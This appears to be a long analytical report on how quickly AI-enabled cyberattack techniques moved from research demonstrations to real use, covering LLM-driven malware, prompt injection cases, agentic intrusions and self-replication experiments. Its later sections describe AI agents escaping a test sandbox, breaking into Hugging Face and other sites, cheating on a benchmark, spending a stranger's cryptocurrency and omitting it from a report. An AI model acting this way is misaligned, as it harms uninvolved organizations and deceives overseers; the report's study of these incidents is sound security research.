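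Two years and four months later, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported that attackers had emailed government bodies a program called LAMEHUG. The program sent written requests to an open-weight Chinese model through Hugging Face's servers and received Windows commands that gathered information about the computer and copied documents. The Ukrainian team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group that ESET calls Sednit, which was also behind LoJax.

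LAMEHUG's author could easily have written those commands into the program, so the model probably added little except disguise. Relying on the model also gave the attackers a new weakness, because the program stopped working if Hugging Face blocked its requests.

Google found another program of this type, PROMPTFLUX, in 2025. It prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device, so it doesn't count as use in the wild.

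PROMPTSPY, an Android back door that ESET discovered, uses Gemini to operate the phone's screen. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described how it sends the model a list of everything on the screen, receives the position of the next tap or swipe, and performs it. ESET had seen it do this to keep the malicious app open. A fixed list of taps would fail on many phones because manufacturers arrange their menus differently. Google thinks PROMPTSPY's makers intended it for other tasks too, since the goal is separate from the fixed part of the prompt.

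### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Two of its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal. The program contained plain English instructions for an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote new scripts on each run to search the victim's files, copy them out and encrypt them. ESET said it had seen no attacks and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, but many news reports did not make this clear.

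A team at New York University's engineering school built PromptLock as a prototype for a paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without any sign of its academic origin. ESET corrected its account after the team recognized its work in the news and said so. According to the university, one complete attack would have cost about 70 cents at commercial AI prices.

Listing ESET's announcement as an attack would have given a lag of minus two days, because the paper appeared on 28 August. It would have looked as if criminals had used the idea before researchers published it. The Spectre exploits on VirusTotal caused a similar problem in 2021. The risk of this mistake is greater with AI, because researchers now build complete working malware, and code written by a model looks the same whoever prompted it.

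Public collections of exploits can also include many that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, according to Google findings reported by Otto. A researcher who used the first posting to date the first demonstration would probably get it wrong.

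### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. *Prompt injection* exploits this by placing hostile instructions in the material. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email may forward all the other messages to a stranger if one message tells it to.

Riley Goodside, an engineer, publicized prompt injection in September 2022 with examples in which users overrode a model's instructions. Within days, pranksters made a remote-work promotion bot on Twitter threaten the president. The bot's owner hadn't agreed to this, so it counts as a real attack by the same rule that counts Elk Cloner as one, and the lag was less than a week.

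Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous than the direct form because the attacker never has to interact with the model directly. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could leave instructions on a web page for a model to read later. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that some academics had hidden text in their papers telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The lag was two years and five months, though nobody lost any money.

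Theft took a little longer to appear. In August 2025, thieves tampered with Nx, a popular programming tool, adding code that prompted any AI assistant on the victim's computer to look for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This was close to prompt injection, but the thieves' code was already running on the computer and could prompt the assistant directly.

In a clearer case, a researcher disclosed in February 2026 that the title of a bug report could hijack an AI agent used by the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, to sort bug reports from the public. About a week later, someone who had apparently used this method to steal Cline's publishing credentials released an unauthorized version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on users' machines. By September, Anthropic was listing prompt injection against OpenClaw among the ordinary methods of opportunistic criminals.

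The three-year delay before thieves used prompt injection probably had more to do with the targets than with the technique. A chatbot that only answers questions has little to steal and no way to send it anywhere. Theft by prompt injection became worthwhile when people gave AI agents access to their mailboxes, code and passwords. Researchers who studied cybercrime communities consider poorly secured agents a more pressing risk than criminals' own use of AI, according to the University of Edinburgh.

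### Agents that break in

In February 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a web browser and other tools, and tested it on 15 flaws in practice websites. It exploited 11 of them, with five attempts at each. In April they tested it on 15 published flaws in real software. It exploited 87 per cent when given the published descriptions but only 7 per cent without them, so finding a flaw was much harder for it than exploiting one.

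The first well-documented criminal use came 16 months after the website experiment. In June 2025 Anthropic identified an extortionist using Claude Code, its programming agent, against at least 17 organizations. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking". People continued to direct the work, and the intruder got in through compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff reach a company's network from outside.

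Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It was aimed at about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. A typical attack went as follows:

1. A person named a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it.
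3. A person read Claude's findings and approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy.
6. A person approved what to take.

The attackers claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and they divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Most of their tools were standard open-source programs for testing networks, so they mainly built the system that connected Claude to those tools.

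Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. The person therefore supplied at most a seventh of the total time in each example. These times understate the importance of people, who still chose the victims and decided whether to go ahead.

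Claude's errors also hindered the attackers, who had to check its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. Anthropic had published no file signatures or server addresses that others could use to look for the same attack, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. The account is still fairly credible because Anthropic had the logs and gained little from admitting that spies had fooled its product. The 80-90% figure is less credible than the basic account because nobody outside the company could recalculate it.

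### How much was automated in 2026

According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the Chinese group's way of working by September 2026. Some needed little skill to do so. PentAGI, a free system that anyone can download, uses AI agents to test a network's defences and automates much of what the Chinese group had to build. Otto reported that Google had seen attackers use PentAGI against organizations across Asia and a similar tool, CAIRN, against an American aerospace organization. Such tools let later attackers follow the first one sooner, just as a published exploit saved Slammer's author much of the work.

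The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

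Criminals suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, used Claude to speed up their existing business. After breaking into one software provider, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password. Anthropic's investigators wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

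Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes two smaller operations from the same report. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university had Claude search for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lone activist used stolen keys to attack European political parties with AI access that other people paid for.

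Google's cases come partly from investigating break-ins, so they don't depend on one AI company's logs. In one case, which CyberInsider dates to the second quarter of 2026, a thief took over an organization's cloud systems and used them to run several AI agents. ITPro reported that the thief used a chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

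In May, Google described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. This case doesn't mark the end of a lag between demonstration and real attacks, because a planned attack doesn't count as a real one.

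In early 2026, an attacker with no background in industrial systems tried and failed to break into the control system of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The security company ThreatDown reported that Claude found the control system during a wider search, identified it as important without being asked, and recommended attacking it.

The most automated case is exploit_agent, which Google described in November. It compares the code of widely used programs before and after a patch, infers which flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against unpatched computers. GPT-4 did badly in 2024 without a description of the flaw, but exploit_agent gets that information from the patch. Google believes that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Its investigators found stolen data on the system's server, much of it apparently from French media, entertainment and education websites.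 Google didn't disclose how many organizations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Who reported it, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, mid-2025 | Much of the work inside networks | Directed it throughout | Anthropic, logs |
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | 80–90% of tactical work | Chose targets, approved attacks and thefts | Anthropic, logs |
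| Water utility, early 2026 | Found the control system, proposed the attack | Directed the wider search | ThreatDown |
| Password theft, spring 2026 | Helped plan, build and run it in under six hours | Gave the prompt and prepared instructions | Google, investigation |
| Russian espionage, 2025–2026 | Phishing, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | Chose targets, adjusted the workflows | Anthropic, logs |
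| ShinyHunters token theft, 2025–2026 | Nearly all of it | Set targets, reviewed stolen data | Anthropic, logs |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Everything from reading the patch to the attack | Built and configured the system | Google, the attackers' server |

### The intervals

| Technique | Demonstration | First reported malicious use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing written by software | SNAP_R, August 2016 | State-backed groups, February 2024 | 7 years 6 months |
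| Malware unlocked by a neural network | DeepLocker, August 2018 | None | At least 8 years 3 months |
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | Twitter prank, September 2022 | Days |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Hidden text in papers, July 2025 | 2 years 5 months (3 years for theft) |
| Malware that asks a model for code | BlackMamba, March 2023 | LAMEHUG, July 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
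| Agents that break into systems | Fang and colleagues, February 2024 | Extortion, June 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
| Agents that exploit known flaws unattended | Fang and colleagues, April 2024 | exploit_agent, November 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

These lags are short compared with the ten years for ransomware, partly because new techniques, like recently published flaws, haven't had time to produce long ones.

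There is also good reason to expect short lags for AI agents, because they do jobs that attackers already do. A gang like ShinyHunters can use an agent without finding new victims or a new way to get paid. The SS7 thieves didn't need to find either in 2017, and their attacks came two years after the technique was demonstrated.

### Where was all the AI crime?

In 2025, after nearly three years of chatbots, sceptics could fairly ask why so little AI-enabled cybercrime was visible. Their best argument is that, although models can write malicious code, a lack of code seldom held criminals back. Criminals could already buy phishing kits and ready-made scripts cheaply. If Herley's account of bank fraud is right, a thief who used AI to steal ten times as many passwords would still be limited by the supply of money mules.

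Schneier (2024), in *How Criminals Are Using Generative AI*, summarized findings that criminals were adopting AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. They had apparently given up training their own models and were instead getting around the safeguards on existing ones. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that research on criminals' online conversations from January to July 2025 found that they generally doubted AI was useful for attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, still described attackers' gains mainly as higher productivity.

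Much of the evidence for AI crime was also poor. In *AI Crime*, a paper for the United Nations' crime research institute, Maras (2026) wrote that deepfakes had "supposedly" helped criminals in several cases. The companies reporting the incidents sold AI or protection against attacks, so they had reasons to make AI seem powerful.

If the sceptics were right, attackers in 2026 would be using AI mainly for preparation, and AI would make little difference to what one person could do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some support to the first prediction. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

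The trend was less favourable to the sceptics. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They scored how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded, and chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for all attackers.

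The prediction about what one person could do was wrong. In the six-hour password theft, the 34-hour token theft and the exploit_agent case, AI did parts of the attack that would once have occupied a skilled person or a team. Google and Anthropic reached similar conclusions from different evidence, so the cases are hard to dismiss as one company's marketing.

The argument about bottlenecks has held up better. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told Matthews that attackers still mostly use "known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse. Rapid7 (2026) found real demand for AI services in the criminal market, but also many short-lived or deceptive products, some of which were ordinary public models sold at inflated prices.

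None of this shows how much extra harm AI has caused. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but one month is a short period, and defenders using AI may also be detecting more attacks. Mosk's data on the Glasswing firms showed no doubling in the number of flaws that attackers used. AI-enabled crime plainly exists, which answers the sceptics' question, but there is still little evidence that it has greatly increased crime overall.

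### From papers to attacks, step by step

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) searched for research papers and real incidents involving AI at each stage of an attack. They gave each stage one of four grades: no demonstrated effect, demonstrated only in papers, demonstrated in real attacks, or in large-scale real use. They concluded that most AI attacks on software were still at the research stage, while AI fraud and deception aimed at people were already happening on a large scale.

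One would expect this difference from the lags. A fraudster can use a chatbot's text immediately, but an attack on software has to work on a particular system. AI only had to be right most of the time to be useful for phishing, so it was good enough for that well before it could get a long series of commands right.

The grades are less well supported for the final stage of an attack, such as stealing data or money, which Guo and colleagues placed in the top category. They point out that most incident reports describe the result but not the procedure, which makes it hard to tell what AI contributed. Some of their evidence is also only a correlation. For example, they cite a 75 per cent rise in cloud intrusions, which may have had causes other than AI.

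Two of the 2025 grades were out of date by 2026. Guo and colleagues had found only research papers on using AI to gain higher access rights or to keep access to a system after breaking in. In the September 2025 campaign, Claude created a hidden user account so that the attackers could return. The Russian group later used AI to register its own devices with victims' organizations for the same purpose. Guru and colleagues found that 22.5 per cent of the banned accounts had used Claude to gain higher access rights or to carry out the final, damaging stages of an attack.

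### Why first use is hard to see

AI companies' logs are the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, because they record what someone asked and what the model did. They don't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. PromptLock used such a model, so if it had been a real attack, no AI company would have had logs of it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that attackers can divide a job among several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it, and that the companies decide what to publish.

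Attackers who use commercial models have become better at hiding it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese groups using software that combines many AI accounts behind a single connection, and scripts that automatically open and cancel premium accounts. Stolen keys make an attacker look like a paying customer. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

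Investigators who have only the damaged computers must infer AI's role from indirect signs. Google's analysts had high confidence that AI had helped write the zero-day exploit of May 2026 because its code was full of textbook-style comments and included a made-up severity score. An attacker can delete such comments in a minute. Inhuman speed is another sign, but ordinary scripts are fast too. Many victims never investigate far enough to find these signs, and the US Justice Department has found that only 15 per cent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

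The best evidence often comes from attackers' mistakes. Gambit Security obtained one attacker's instructions to Claude Code after gaining access to the attacker's private servers. Google learned how exploit_agent worked because its operators had left a server exposed. That system used locally hosted models as well as commercial ones, so even the AI companies' combined logs would have recorded only part of its activity.

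For these reasons, the lags in the table are probably too long. The error is likely to grow as open-weight models improve, because capable attackers will have less need for a service that keeps records. It is probably also largest for careful spies, as it was with EternalBlue and hard-disk firmware.

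## AI agents that spread or break in on their own, 2023 to 2026

People started every attack in the previous section, including exploit_agent, which criminals built and then left to run. During 2026, AI agents also broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Researchers showed that year that agents could copy an AI model from one computer to the next by breaking into each in turn. So far, the agents that broke in without being told to don't appear to have copied themselves, and the agents that copied models did so because researchers told them to.

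### What a model needs in order to copy itself

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI model sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human control. This is much harder for a language model than for an ordinary worm. The Slammer worm took up 404 bytes and ran on any machine with the right flaw. A language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, can take up more than 100 gigabytes. Each copy also needs software to run the weights, a *harness* (the program that connects the model to tools such as a command line), and usually a powerful graphics processor.

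Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divide the job into four steps:

1. Get resources, such as money or a rented server.
2. Obtain the weights. Anyone can download those of an open-weight model, but an agent would have to steal a closed model's weights from its developer.
3. Get the copy running on the new machine.
4. Keep it running there for a long time.

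An agent that can break into other people's computers doesn't need to rent any, so hacking can replace most of the first step. A model may also be able to do all this but never try, and most tests measure only whether it can.

### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 before its release and found it ineffective at replicating. That December the same evaluators, by then called METR, reported that the agents they tested on twelve tasks related to replication could complete only the easiest ones.

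Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that AI had crossed a "red line" by replicating itself. In their later work, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. But the researchers had given the agents direct access to the place where the copy would run, so the agents didn't have to break in. Nor did they have to steal the model's weights, which were already public. The experiments showed that a model could install and start a copy of itself, which is the third of the four steps. That was a real advance on 2023, but the agents were still far from being able to spread against their victims' wishes.

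In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that covered all four steps. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of replicating, though they succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. Models were good at obtaining computing power from cloud companies, but they struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines.

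RepliBench tested the parts of self-replication separately, and AISI warned that passing every test would not guarantee success at the whole task. The overall chance of failure grows with each step. An agent that succeeds at each of four steps 60 per cent of the time, with one attempt at each, will complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

### Palisade's test of hacking and copying together

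The next year, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested breaking in and copying as a single task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one computer and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They prompted the agent to break in, find the password for remote access and install a working AI model. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

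Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81 per cent). Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in two of 36 (6 per cent). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The exclusion makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in four of 40 runs, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, or 15 per cent of all its runs.

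The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than copying themselves, because their own weights are on their makers' servers. Air and colleagues gave the same job to Qwen models, which did copy their own weights. The best result was 33 per cent, from a version with 27 billion parameters.

Opus 4.6 made the jump from 6 to 81 per cent mainly by being better at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run, not by being better at hacking. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy answering requests in two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries had been weak at the same things in RepliBench.

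Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts against the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9 per cent against a second, and the copies of those copies in 6 per cent against a third. With one attempt at each target, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand runs. A real worm could make repeated attempts, though. At 6 per cent, a copy would need an average of about 17 attempts on suitable machines to produce one more. In a separate demonstration, after a single prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

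Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought the "genuinely new" part was the speed of improvement.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team based mainly at the University of Toronto described a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). WannaCry, by contrast, carried one way of breaking in, so a single patch stopped it. The new worm uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. It examines a machine, guesses its vulnerabilities, writes an attack and revises it if it fails. If the compromised machine has a suitable graphics processor, the worm installs the model there too. Copies on weaker machines, such as smart devices, send their queries to the model on stronger ones.

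Guan and colleagues ran the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. Because the worm sometimes altered its own code, the researchers checked the machines for signs of infection instead of relying on the worm's logs.

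Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In most of the failures, the model chose the right approach but wrote faulty code. The worm still took over most of the network because other copies retried the machines where an attempt had failed.

The worm could also use flaws published after its model's training ended. On three extra machines with flaws from April and May 2026, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, with access to public information about those flaws. Its operator would only have to keep supplying it with the latest security notices, whereas the operators of the botnets in Trustwave's decoy experiment had to add each new exploit themselves.

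It spread much more slowly than earlier worms. It infected twenty machines in a week, or about one every eight hours, while WannaCry infected about 230,000 in seven hours. The number of infections also grew roughly in a straight line at first, instead of doubling. A slow worm gives administrators time to react, if they notice it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how long a malicious version would go unnoticed.

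The fifteen runs didn't fully test whether the worm could support itself. To save equipment, every copy used a shared pool of graphics processors, so the worm spread its own program but not the model it depended on. In a separate test that included installing the model, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues had also written tools that did much of the work of installing a copy, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

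### Television boxes

Few household devices have a graphics processor that could run the models in these two tests. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, its employees Zhou and Freeman (2026) explored whether cheaper hardware would work. They divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together the boxes ran it slowly.

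A second experiment tested spreading. Zhou and Freeman put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the others, copy itself and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

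Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon after. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take two months to go from one device to a million. Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would have taken less than three minutes if it had found enough machines. Restarting a computer cleared Slammer from its memory, but Zhou and Freeman think an AI replicator would be hard to get rid of because it would have no central point to shut off and could adapt to unfamiliar devices.

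Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had started the worms, that the researchers had told them to spread and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer thought the researchers had set up the experiment to succeed, and that it still didn't show what the headline claimed. This is a fair description of the experiment. Nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. But Anthropic presented that as a forecast, which could still be right, depending on whether small models keep improving at the same rate and how much harder real devices are to break into than ones without a login.

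### What the tests made easy

| | Palisade, May | Toronto, June | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Researchers supplied the address | The worm searched, but every machine was vulnerable | The worm searched a network of eight |
| Getting in | One simple flaw per machine, no defences | At least one planted flaw per machine, no defences | No login needed |
| Running the model | Every target had suitable graphics processors | A shared pool of processors, except in a separate test | Cloud computers imitated the devices |

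The help with finding targets probably matters most. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right processors. Few internet servers have those processors. Their test targets also stored the remote-access password where an intruder could find it, which real web applications seldom do.

Planting known flaws is a less serious simplification, because real machines often go unpatched. Many still lacked a two-month-old patch when WannaCry spread, and the Toronto network included the flaw it exploited. The effect of leaving out defences is harder to judge, because moving 100 gigabytes of weights onto a server is conspicuous, but companies that work with AI do it routinely.

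### The break-in at Hugging Face

All three teams told their agents to attack the machines on the test network. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with the test.

The test was ExploitGym, published in May. It has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. Some tasks may have no known solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products, to find out what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they got access to the internet and to one another.

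Agents that were stuck on their tasks started to look elsewhere for the answers. On 9 July, one of them took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, but found nothing useful. The next day, another found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed on the public internet. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, agents used such credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's own systems and look for a dataset related to ExploitGym.

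They ran commands on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

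The agents spent days attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores. Most already had the flags, which they had worked out by cheating, but some had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. Of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to one another, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

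Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that using the leaked credentials against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed this against reaching a solution.

### Other incidents

Anthropic also disclosed its three incidents in July, but they had a different cause. Its models could have mistaken the real organizations for part of the simulation described in their prompt, whereas OpenAI's agents had evidence that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task.

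In some cases agents misused a website without breaking into it. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, in May and June, apparently to coordinate with one another, and that nobody noticed until late August. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) put the number of messages at about 18,000. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers then found traces of the agents on at least 12 more sites. The wiki case wouldn't meet CISA's definition of an attack, because anyone can edit the site. It still counts as an autonomous incident, since no person intended the thousands of messages the agents left on somebody else's website.

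Later reports concerned agents doing routine tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reported that the research group Transluce had found such agents looking for flaws in data providers' websites. Australia disclosed at the same time that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public government information. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that agents had also targeted a US data site and the University of New Mexico, and suggested that they may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as late as September.

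Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates break-ins, then counted 55 websites from which OpenAI agents had taken data between March and 20 September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists the FBI's crime statistics site and the Mayo Clinic among them. Most of the data was public, so 55 is not a count of break-ins. But in October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) described models that had been looking up public data and went on to forge access tokens and copy non-public records. Another model ran out of funds for a programming task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

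All of this has caused little known harm compared with WannaCry or NotPetya. The victims lost some private data and a good deal of staff time, and OpenAI delayed some of its training.

### Why there was so little delay

The length of the lag depends, as usual, on where one starts.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agents break into practice websites | February 2024 | 2 years 5 months |
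| GPT-4 agents exploit published flaws in real software | April 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 months |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | 2 months |

The two-month figure is the least useful because ExploitGym measures an ability that some models already had. OpenAI's agents were misusing the company's own systems in May, and some of the activity that Asymmetric Security traced began in March, so a slightly different choice of incident would make the lag negative. Under the definition used for every other technique, the lag starts in 2024 and is a little over two years.

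That lag is no shorter than the one for SS7 theft, but for most of those two years the models weren't good enough. GPT-4 could seldom exploit a flaw without a description of it, so an agent with that limit couldn't work its way through an unfamiliar company's network. Mythos Preview was far better at this in April 2026. OpenAI began the training that produced its research model in May or June, and by 11 July the model was inside Hugging Face's systems.

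Young and Yung had a working ransomware virus in the mid-1990s, but criminals took ten years to start using the technique and longer to profit from it. Someone had to think of the idea or read about it, decide it was worth the effort, and find ways to reach victims and collect money from them. None of this was necessary when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, and the agents had no use for money. They had a difficult test, a great deal of computing time and a way onto the internet. The break-in happened almost as soon as the models were capable of it because it didn't require an attacker with a motive.

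Exploit_agent can be roughly compared with the accident at Hugging Face, since it also broke into systems without a person taking part. Google described it in November, four months after the accident, even though criminals had good reason to want such a tool. This order is consistent with accidents needing fewer conditions than crimes, but the evidence is weak. There is only one case of each kind, and exploit_agent may have been running for some time before Google found it. OpenAI also had a better model than the criminals could get, which could explain why the accident came first.

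Accidents can also happen early even when they are rare per run, because AI companies run so many tests. Anthropic's review found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. A criminal would give up on a method that worked that rarely, but a company that runs its models hundreds of thousands of times will have several intrusions at that rate.

### Is a laboratory "the wild"?

One could argue that none of this happened in the wild. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, chosen a hacking test, and used a model it never meant to release. On this view, the July break-in was a laboratory accident, like the worm that disabled a hundred of Xerox's Altos, and is weak evidence about AI agents in ordinary use.

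The comparison with Xerox fails because Shoch and Hupp's worm stayed on their employer's network, while Hugging Face had not agreed to be involved. That difference affects how an attack is dated. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, but that does not matter to the victim. Morris also launched his worm from a university computer, perhaps to make a point about security. An experimental agent that escaped its test and mined cryptocurrency, which researchers linked to Alibaba described in December 2025, may be a closer parallel to the Xerox worm.

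The reply is stronger as an objection to drawing general conclusions. The July agents had been told to exploit software, though not Hugging Face's, and they kept working on tasks that may have been impossible. Few customers use AI agents this way. The break-in is therefore good evidence about the risks of testing powerful models, but much weaker evidence about the risks of, say, an agent that books flights.

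The reports from September and October narrow that gap. Transluce found agents probing for flaws during the routine job of fetching public data, so hacking tests aren't the only cause of this behaviour. An obstacle to finishing the task, such as a dataset that isn't public or an empty wallet, may be enough. But the reports list cases without giving the number of ordinary tasks in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

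### Copying without a reason to copy

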